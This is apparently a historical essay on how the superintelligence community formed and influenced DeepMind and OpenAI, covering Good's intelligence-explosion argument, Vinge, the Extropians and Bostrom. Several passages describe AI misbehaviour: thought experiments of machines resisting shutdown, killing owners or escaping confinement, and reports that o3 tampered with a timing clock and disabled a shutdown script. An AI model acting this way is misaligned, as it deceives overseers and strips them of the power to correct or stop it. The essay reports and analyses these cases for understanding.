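# How the superintelligence community formed, and what it did to the first AI labs

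## The people, the ideas and the dates

The superintelligence community is a loose group of philosophers, futurists, programmers and donors who have focused since the 1990s on machines far smarter than people. Its early members met on email lists, and many looked forward to such machines. Several later concluded that the machines could kill everyone, and they set up institutes to work out how to prevent it. Some members knew, funded or inspired the founders of DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, and of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Participants and outsiders still disagree about what brought the group together and how much it changed the two labs.

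### The terms

For most of its history, AI was narrow. A chess program that could beat the world champion, for example, could not book a train ticket. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. A single AGI system could book the ticket, draft a lease and learn a new job from a manual.

Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher at Oxford who did most to spread the word "superintelligence", uses it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Burden et al. (2023) note in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that he deliberately left open how anyone would build it. A modern chess program has that sort of lead over people only at chess, while a superintelligence would also have it in surgery, contract law and computer design.

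Skill at designing computers matters most because a machine with that skill could design a machine with more of it. I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, argued that machines would then improve ever faster, and he called this the intelligence explosion. It is roughly like a machine shop whose lathes can make more accurate lathes, if each generation arrives sooner than the last.

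Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the mind. Transhumanists would go beyond spectacles and vaccines, which hardly anyone objects to, to drugs that stop ageing or implants that enlarge memory. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that they break with ordinary politics by rejecting one assumption, that human nature stays fixed while wealth, tools and culture change.

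The Extropians were a libertarian and very optimistic transhumanist circle of the late 1980s to the 2000s. The British philosopher Max More created their outlook, which Timelines' *Timeline of transhumanism* summarizes as a wish to overcome every limit, especially mortality. They had a magazine, *Extropy*, and an email list with thousands of subscribers over the years. The circle was more like a busy hobby forum than a political party, and most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*.

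An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Examples include an asteroid that kills everybody and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not count if the survivors were free to rebuild.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer born in 1979, coined the term "Friendly AI" for AI whose goals are reliably good for people. One difficulty is that instructions can be followed too literally. A caretaker asked for the lowest possible heating bill may switch off the boiler in January. People use the later term "alignment" more broadly. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. By that definition, a system that faithfully served a swindler would be aligned with the swindler,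 but it would not be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its stated purpose in tax filings was at first to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By 2013 this had become ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence, whoever created it, had a positive impact. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

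The rationalists are the community that grew from Yudkowsky's writing and from LessWrong, the website he started in 2009. They study how people fool themselves, for example by expecting a new kitchen to take a month when the last one took four. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good per unit of money or effort. A donor might compare how many lives a thousand dollars would save if spent on mosquito nets or on a new hospital wing, and give to whichever saves more. Many such donors came to fund work on AI risk. The superintelligence community spans these overlapping circles, from the Extropian list to LessWrong and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

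### Where the word "singularity" came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x has a singularity at zero, because division by zero has no answer. An essential singularity is more extreme, because the function takes almost every possible value within any distance of the point, however small.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the term to history. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute to his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Past that point, human affairs as the two men knew them could not continue. Ulam did not date the conversation or mention thinking machines. It is also unclear whether von Neumann used the word or Ulam supplied it when he wrote the conversation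 up. Burden et al. credit von Neumann with the first use, but Ulam's recollection, printed a year after von Neumann's death, is weak evidence for that.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He used "singularity" in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. He then wrote a fuller essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In it he distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. He thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind,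 whereas he himself considered the creation of minds greater than human essential. People would then be like the family dog, which can learn when dinner comes but cannot foresee why the family is about to move house.

In the sense that became standard, the Singularity is the point past which people can no longer foresee or steer technological change, usually because of superintelligence. It is a broader idea than Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge named four routes to it, of which AI was only one. The others were that computer networks might "wake up", that people might merge closely with their computers, and that biologists might improve the brain. Later writers often treated the two ideas as one. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Yudkowsky's own institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, presents "technological singularity" as a later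 name for what Good had described. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the word's best-known popular champion, dated the Singularity to 2045 and expected the result to be good. Vinge had been less sure of both. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

### The dates

According to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, were key funders of the early institutes. Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former computer game designer, and Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist, founded DeepMind with the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched OpenAI with Greg Brockman,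 Ilya Sutskever and other engineers and researchers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Good publishes his paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" |
| January 1983 | Vinge uses "singularity" in *Omni* |
| 1988 | More and Tom Morrow bring out the first issue of *Extropy* |
| 1991 | The Extropians open their email list |
| March 1993 | Vinge presents his essay on the Singularity |
| 1998 | Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
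| July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Thiel matches $100,000 of other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
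| December 2010 to January 2011 | Tallinn and Edwin Evans offer to match up to $125,000 for the Singularity Institute |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, gathers AI researchers and worriers in Puerto Rico |
| December 2015 | Musk, Altman and their colleagues announce OpenAI as a nonprofit |

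The spacing is uneven. Twenty-three years separate Good's paper from the first issue of *Extropy*, while only fifteen separate the Singularity Institute from OpenAI.

### Two disputed questions

People who accept everything in that table still disagree about what formed the community. Some credit Good's argument, saying that it is hard to dismiss once a person has followed it and that the community consists of the people it convinced. Others credit transhumanism, which had already gathered people who wanted to escape human limits, and superintelligence was at first one of their hopes. A third group credits writers, above all Vinge and Yudkowsky, who found the readers, gave them a vocabulary and built places for them to meet. A fourth group credits backers, because such ideas had been in print for decades and became institutions only when Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and a few other rich people funded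 them.

These answers can all be partly true, but they differ on what was indispensable, and so on what the historical record should show. If the argument was enough, people with no tie to transhumanism should have reached the same worry on their own. If money was decisive, the institutes should have stayed tiny until a large donor arrived.

The other dispute is about what the community changed in the labs. It may have given the founders their reasons for starting them, or only a way of talking about plans they would have pursued anyway. It may explain why OpenAI began as a nonprofit, though recruitment, tax and rivalry with Google may also explain it. People also disagree about whether the founders' early promises restrained anyone once more money was involved, and whether warnings about superintelligence drew talent and capital into building it.

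### The evidence, and how it misleads

Email lists are the best source for the 1990s because they preserve what people wrote before they knew how things would turn out, but the surviving records are incomplete. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reported that the Extropians' posts from before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers. After a reader, Wei Dai, found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. The public archive still lacks the list's first five years, so an idea that first appears in it in 1996 may already have been common on the list in 1992.

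The owners of web pages and blogs can change them after publication, so a quotation from one is good evidence only if it comes with the date of the version quoted. Bostrom's explanation of transhumanism dates from 1998, but the version on his website has been revised and includes a postscript from 2001. Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" in January 2000, and by September large parts of it were labelled obsolete. Burden et al. report that he has since disowned most of what he wrote before 2002.

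Chronologies compiled later contain errors of their own. The Timelines entry for Good's paper lists it as written in 1965 and formally published in 1966. Good's own note to the paper, reproduced in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, dates the first draft to April 1963, after talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and the amended version to May 1964. The library record for *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives 1965 as the year of the printed volume. A difference of a year or two matters little here, but it could settle a dispute over who had an idea first.

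The choice of what to include also distorts the history, though more subtly. Several older books are in the AI safety chronology partly because MIRI listed them in 2013 as earlier work on its subject. Insiders have long traced their own intellectual ancestry this way. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with a human desire for new capacities, which it describes as being as old as the species. A surviving Extropian message, *History of transhumanism*, recommends a 1995 conference talk that traced "extropic thinking" back to ancient times. Such histories are good at finding resemblances between thinkers, but they seldom show that the later thinker had read the earlier one.

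Recollections need the most care, because fame changes what people find worth remembering. Vinge described his 1982 panel nineteen years later, when his word had become famous. His account is probably sound, since the *Omni* piece followed within about a year, but the dictionary's earliest printed example is from 1983, and its editors are still asking for older ones. Recollections of who first warned Musk, or who first thought of a nonprofit laboratory, deserve more suspicion, because the laboratories are now worth hundreds of billions of dollars and there is more credit and blame at stake.

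Lawsuits add a direct motive to tell the story selectively. Musk left OpenAI's board three years after helping to start the organization, and he sued in 2024. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), published when the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, reported his allegation that Altman and Brockman had swindled him and betrayed the founding. The case made public private emails, text messages and notes from OpenAI's first years. No other source comes as close to the founders' thinking at the time, but lawyers chose these documents to win a case. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal. It also compared a line from his court filing, in which he wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", with a longer extract from 2017 in which he talked of turning the nonprofit into a "B-corp" or "C-corp", both forms of for-profit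 company. The longer extract does change the meaning, but it calls for the same caution because a defendant selected it.

No court has decided what the founders promised one another in 2015. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge agreed. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, stressed that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Where an email from 2015 conflicts with testimony from 2026, the email is the better guide, but a founder writing to a man who might fund the whole venture had reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear.

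## The view that an argument formed the community

The simplest account of how the community formed is that Good's argument convinced its members, regardless of their politics or friends. Some members remember it that way. Luke Muehlhauser, who took over the Singularity Institute in 2011, has written that he read Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion before he knew what transhumanism or the Singularity was. He thought the paragraph was probably correct and that it changed everything. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers dated his interest in such ideas to his student days, before he first heard the word "singularity" in 1997.

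The texts are a better test of this view than members' memories, because most people would rather remember being persuaded by an argument than by their friends. If an argument formed the community, the texts should contain one strong enough to persuade a stranger, and strangers should have begun to gather soon after it appeared.

### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, who had worked out the basic theory of computers in the 1930s, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. He thought that once machines could think at all, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He was vague about how this would happen, but pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking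 to one another.

Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park and talked with him there about thinking machines, supplied a mechanism. By 1959 he expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, according to a paper quoted in the timeline Muehlhauser compiled as lukeprog. He wrote that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, dates the idea slightly too late, to 1960, when IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

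The 1965 paper made the argument famous. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and he needed only one more sentence to reach the explosion. With the steps he left out, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
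3. It will therefore be able to design a machine better than itself.
4. Each improvement will make the next one at least as easy.
5. Nobody, human or machine, will stop the process.
6. So machine intelligence will rise explosively and leave people far behind.

I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The weak premise is the fourth, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy, and he neither stated nor defended it. Even a skilled designer may find each improvement harder than the last, because the easy ones tend to come first. A runner may take two minutes off her five-kilometre time in her first month of training and only two seconds in her twentieth, although by then she knows far more about how to train.

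A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10% more capable, and each later percentage gain is r times the one before. The machine's capability is then (1 + 0.1)(1 + 0.1r)(1 + 0.1r²)... times its starting level, with one factor for each redesign.

| r | First four gains | After 20 redesigns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 1.21 times the start | Levels off near 1.21 times |
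| 0.9 | 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% | 2.35 times | Levels off near 2.65 times |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 6.7 times | Grows by 10% a round without limit |
| 1.2 | 10%, 12%, 14.4%, 17.3% | About 86,000 times | Grows ever faster |

All four machines begin with the same 10% gain, so the first redesign can't show which machine is which. If r is below 1, the machine plateaus no matter how many redesigns follow, and Good gave no reason to expect r to be above or below 1.

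The calculation gives the growth per redesign, and a redesign may take an afternoon or a decade. With r at 1 and one redesign a year, the machine becomes nearly seven times as capable in twenty years, which is fast growth but hardly an explosion. For an explosion, the redesigns would also have to speed up. Chalmers treats this as a separate idea, the "speed explosion", and credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are computers. Each doubling makes the designers twice as fast, so the first takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. The laws of physics would end the series well before that, but perhaps at a level far above the human one.

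Good himself was hopeful. He began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times what one economist had reckoned John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world, though he added that the value could be negative. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is nearly circular, because a machine that gives honest advice on its own control is already mostly under control.

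Barrat complains that people who quote the passage almost always omit the condition, and Chalmers omitted it. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent anyone from holding the machines back.

### Vinge on locks and laws

Good mentioned control only in passing, and Vinge's 1993 essay made it the main subject. Vinge quoted Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine, including the condition that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, but objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

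He then argued against the obvious remedies. One, suggested by the engineer Eric Drexler, was to lock the machine up and use only its answers. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. An hour of the masters' time would give a prisoner about 114 years to compose helpful advice that would also set him free. Another remedy was to build rules into the machine. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less able, so competitors would prefer versions without them. He also argued that banning the work would only ensure that somebody else did it first, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage.

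Vinge's assertion that competition always wins is the best early defence of the premise that nobody will stop the process, but it depends more on politics than on computing. Human cloning is one case against it, since many countries ban it and nobody is known to have done it, although a cloned baby would give no army an advantage. Soldiers have tended to agree with Vinge. When Chalmers discussed superintelligence with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they doubted that their government would prevent the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

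### Why a clever machine might not be kind

The argument also needed a claim about what the machines would try to do, because an intelligence explosion would be good news if greater intelligence brought better values. That part took shape much later. Bostrom's first paper on the subject, in 1998, was mainly about when superhuman AI would arrive. He compared estimates of the brain's computing power with the growth of hardware, and made a case for the first third of the 21st century.

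In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) discussed motives, using an example that is still common in the field. A superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It resists any attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. It has no malice toward anyone. The Singularity Institute, summarizing its own position, wrote that the plausible danger comes from indifference, since people need scarce resources that a machine could put to other uses.

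The example rests on two general claims, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, as a miser might want money with no thought of spending it. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Under that definition, a brilliant planner could without contradiction care only about paperclips, or about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

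Bostrom's argument allows for an objection many philosophers would raise, that a mind which really understood morality would be moved by it. Even if moral facts exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan very well and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, for instance at arranging for all his dental work to happen on Tuesdays.

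Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple machine could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only what is possible, not how likely a given goal is or how hard it would be to install a good one. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) identifies a further assumption, that a machine could have final goals that stay fixed and override everything else. People rarely have goals like that, since someone who lives for work at thirty may care most about gardening at sixty.

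The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals require some of the same means. A would-be surgeon, a novelist and a smuggler all need money and need to stay alive. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already worked out what this might mean for machines. He presented the paper at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. According to *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), from his own website, Self-Aware Systems, he told the audience that almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference, would converge on the same pattern.

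His best-known case is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains how the robot would reason. It picks whichever action leads to the most and best chess. It can't play while unplugged, so it acts to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects its owner to keep trying, its best option is to kill the owner, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. By the same reasoning, it protects itself from damage, keeps spare copies of its data and guards its resources.

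Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom preferred to avoid the word, observing that people have no drive to file tax returns even though filing one serves nearly everybody's purposes. He also thought that for software, keeping the same goal mattered more than surviving as a particular copy, since any other copy with that goal could pursue it. But a machine might change even its goal if others could inspect it. For example, if nobody would trade with it, it might make itself value keeping promises so that it could get better deals.

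Critics have found this argument too neat. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, interprets Omohundro as saying that existing AIs already seek goals for which any means are justified. The chess programs of 2008 did not do this, because they searched through positions on a board and had no representation of a plug, an owner or themselves. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a machine that knows a good deal about the world, plans far ahead and judges every outcome by a single measure. It is an open question how closely any real system will resemble such a machine.

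The paperclip thought experiment has the same limit. It can show that enormous intelligence is compatible with a worthless goal, which answers anyone who is sure that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to reject such a goal. But it cannot show that such a machine is likely, because the goal is assumed from the start. Judging how likely it is requires evidence about actual machines.

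Accounts of the paperclip example differ on how the machine got its goal. Most readers assume that a factory owner asked for paperclips and got too many. An entry on the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* page traces the idea to a message by Yudkowsky on the Extropian list, and reports that he has since described a different lesson. In his version, the designers aimed at some other goal, and the machine's internal workings settled on one that looks arbitrary to people, such as making tiny molecular squiggles. Better instructions would help against the first kind of accident but not the second. Yudkowsky gave this explanation years later, however, and Bostrom's 2003 paper describes only a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing the goal system.

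### The dispute over a sudden takeoff

Even members of the community disagreed about the weak premise. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated it for weeks with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before earning his doctorate, and he had been on the Extropian list since it opened.

Yudkowsky thought that a single project might go from a fairly unimpressive AI to one that could overpower the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He based this partly on evolution. Natural selection took only a few million years to get from the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans to humans, whose brains are about three times larger but have much the same general plan, yet humans can do things far beyond chimpanzees, such as travel to the moon. He took this as evidence that improvements in brain design did not bring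 diminishing returns around the human level. He also pointed out that scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to rebuild their own brains, whereas an AI could use each improvement to help make the next. He compared this to the first atomic pile, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away as long as each splitting atom caused slightly less than one more to split on average, but once that number rose slightly above one, the output doubled every couple of minutes. Yudkowsky argued that AI would improve gradually only if returns shrank at just the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

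Hanson expected huge changes as well. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow many times faster, and he thought another such jump, perhaps from computer copies of human brains, might make it double in weeks or months. But he doubted that one team would capture all the gains. He thought progress comes from many small improvements, most of them made outside any one team, so a group that relied on its own would fall behind those that traded and copied. His example was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which built the computer mouse and other tools in the 1960s in the hope that better tools would help the team make still better ones. The tools were excellent and the rest of the industry adopted them, but the laboratory did not outgrow the industry. Hanson also distrusted abstractions such as Yudkowsky's "recursion", which nobody had tested, whereas economists had tested their ideas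 about growth on centuries of data.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson persuaded the other. Yudkowsky was extrapolating from very few data points, since evolution produced human intelligence only once. Hanson's evidence came from firms whose workers could not copy themselves overnight or edit their own brains, and AI was supposed to be able to do both. The most telling fact about whether the argument formed the community may be that Hanson remained a prominent member after rejecting the sudden version of it, so members evidently did not have to believe that version.

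Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form two years later. He divided it into three claims: that AI will reach the human level, that it will soon pass the best human, and that it will then exceed people as far as people exceed mice. He gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to imitate it closely, and blind evolution has already produced intelligence once, so deliberate designers should manage it faster. To get beyond the human level, engineers need a method that they can keep improving. Programming and machine learning probably qualify, but sexual reproduction does not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

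He identified the same weak point, which he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, and illustrated them with the series 10%, 5%, 2.5%, which is the first row of the table above. His main reply was that small differences in ability can have enormous effects. His example was Turing, who designed a computer, which the average person does not do, even though his brain was not so different from an average one. The reply is suggestive but weak, because Turing also had colleagues, universities and a century of mathematics to build on, and the example gives no value for r.

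Chalmers acknowledged that the argument depends on what "10% more intelligent" means. He noted that for almost any scale on which the argument succeeds, there is another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. He concluded that an intelligence explosion was a serious possibility within centuries, and that if anything prevented it, the most likely cause would be a choice by people or machines not to continue.

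Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combined the two halves of the argument in 2014 and reached far more readers than any of these papers. He treated the speed of improvement as the effort and skill put into improving a system, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. This restates the question about r without answering it. If each generation of designers is twice as good but the problems are three times as hard, progress slows down.

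### What the machines of 2025 and 2026 add

When the community formed, nobody could check any of this against a working system, but some of it can now be checked. AI does a growing part of the work of improving AI, so the premises about machines that design machines look much more plausible than they did in 1965. An early and unusually well-measured case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. It uses the company's Gemini models to write programs, tests them and builds on the best. Among other things, it found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%, so a model helped slightly to make its successor.

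That is a first gain, like the 10% in the worked example, and by itself it does not show how large the next will be. The labs' rapid progress since then does not show this either, because they have also bought far more chips and hired far more people. To estimate r, somebody would have to hold chips and staff constant and check whether each generation of models still improved the next by as much as before. The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky also remains open. Several rival companies have advanced within months of one another and learned from one another's work, much as Hanson would have expected, but Yudkowsky's claim was about AI that no longer needs human researchers.

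The other half of the argument has gained some support. In June 2025 METR, a group that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it tampered with the clock that measured the speed. The testers asked the model whether the user had intended this, and its answer was no. Training had rewarded high scores, which were a poor measure of what people wanted. This is a milder version of the paperclip story, and it supports the claim that a system can understand its users' wishes well and still do something else.

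The evidence on shutdown is more ambiguous. In 2025 Palisade Research, another testing group, found that o3 sometimes disabled a script that was about to switch it off mid-task, in some runs even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment but told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the task, and the models complied. Confusion about which instruction took priority may explain the behaviour better than a general tendency towards self-preservation. But Omohundro's chess robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either. It resists being switched off so that it can keep playing chess, much as the models disabled the script to finish their sums.

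These events bear on whether the early members were right, but they cannot explain why those members gathered decades earlier.

### Twenty-five years without a community

If Good's argument was enough to create a community, one should have appeared in the late 1960s, not with the Extropians some 25 years after his paper. The idea was not forgotten in between. In 1966, according to lukeprog's timeline, a writer named Cade argued that any nation led by a superhuman machine would dominate the others, so sooner or later some nation would build one. In 1970 Good answered the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off. He wrote that the machine might recommend well-paid older operators who did not fear for their jobs, then replace them with robots, and have its opponents mocked and later imprisoned. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should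 with politicians.

In the same paper, Good called for someone to start an association to consider the question, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. Nobody started the association. For four decades, it seems, no published article cited the paper for its ideas about superintelligence.

A defender of the argument could say that hardly anyone had seen it. Turing's radio talk did not appear in print until 1996. Good discussed ultraintelligent machines in about four pages of a paper more than fifty pages long, most of which is about memory, meaning and the brain. Chalmers observes that the argument made little impression at the time, and suspects that its highly speculative flavour put academics off. But obscurity explains the general public's lack of response better than that of computer scientists, some of whom reached similar conclusions on their own, as Solomonoff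 did in 1985.

Several leading AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected machines to match people within a few decades, but they showed very little interest in what would happen next. If the argument alone could move anyone, it should have moved some of them. This weakens another possible excuse for the argument's lack of effect, that few people in 1965 could take its first premise seriously when computers filled rooms and could barely play chess.

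The order of the texts is another problem for this view. Good and Vinge described the intelligence explosion and the problem of control, but the paperclips, the chess robot and the orthogonality thesis all came after the Extropian list had opened. Omohundro's 2008 paper and Bostrom's 2012 paper came after Yudkowsky had founded his institute. The community produced much of the argument that convinces people today. Chalmers is an example of how that argument then spread. The ideas had interested him since he was a student, but by his own account an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, prompted him to think further about them.

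Accepting the argument also did not settle what to do. The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but he thought people should hurry to build them anyway, because a bigger and more capable civilization had better odds against viruses and asteroids. Bostrom concluded, in the paper that introduced many readers to the paperclips, that the overall risk was probably lowest if superintelligence came as soon as possible, though "with great care". Yudkowsky had also wanted to hasten it before he changed his mind.

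The argument does explain why this subject broke away from the others. People on the Extropian list also discussed cryonics, nanotechnology and private money, but none of those topics gained an Oxford institute and a following among people who had no interest in the rest. A stranger could follow the argument in a paragraph, which was a great advantage once there was somewhere to discuss it. No such place existed in 1970, and the people who eventually provided one hoped above all to avoid death.

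## The view that transhumanism formed the community

The Extropians took practical steps against death. Many came to the movement through cryonics, which the American writer Robert Ettinger launched with a book in 1962. Ettinger reasoned that chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures, so liquid nitrogen could preserve a body until medicine could repair both the damage from freezing and whatever caused the death. Bostrom writes that two of the first cryonics organizations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw.

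Anyone who pays for cryonics is betting that people in the future will have far better technology. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described molecule-sized devices that could rebuild tissue atom by atom. A superintelligence could presumably design such devices much sooner than people could. An Extropian might therefore take an interest in AI because he hoped to be revived, even if he had never read Good.

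If transhumanism formed the community, its early members should typically have been transhumanists first, and their talk of superintelligence should have grown out of wider transhumanist hopes. Some critics go further and argue that the community also inherited its doctrines from transhumanism, and that transhumanism had inherited them from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity's inherited traits by controlling who has children.

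### A magazine, a list and a handshake

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, reading X-Men comics and sketching rocket boots. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, reported that More became the first person in Europe to sign up with the cryonics company Alcor while a student at Oxford. He moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Tom Bell, a fellow graduate student who wrote under the name Tom Morrow. In 1988 they printed 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

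Superintelligence was one topic among many. Neural's *Extropy n.2* gives the index of a 1993 issue, which lists Moravec's essay "Pigs in cyberspace", a piece by the programmer Hal Finney on electronic cash, one on computers built from molecules, and one by More on improving oneself through technology.

More summed up the outlook in five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order is the kind a market produces without anybody in charge, as when a city gets its bread every morning although no official plans the deliveries. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the transhumanist think tank IEET, traces this principle to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. More later replaced it with "open society", which was less plainly libertarian. In 1995 he still wanted the oceans and the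 air to be privately owned, so that polluters would have to pay the owners.

The Extropians had their own customs. McClellan described a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake in which two people linked hands and reached for the sky. Members took optimistic new names, such as Mark Plus and Jay Prime Positive. At a meeting in a Los Angeles apartment, Jay tried to end his handshake with a leap, but the ceiling was too low. He was looking forward to the Far Edge Party, where the immortal Extropians would meet on the far side of the universe and show one another their holiday slides. Regina Pancake, who made props for science fiction films, found the group through signing up to be frozen, which she did after a car crash. Three members in Sunnyvale shared a house, the Exclave, to make one another more productive.

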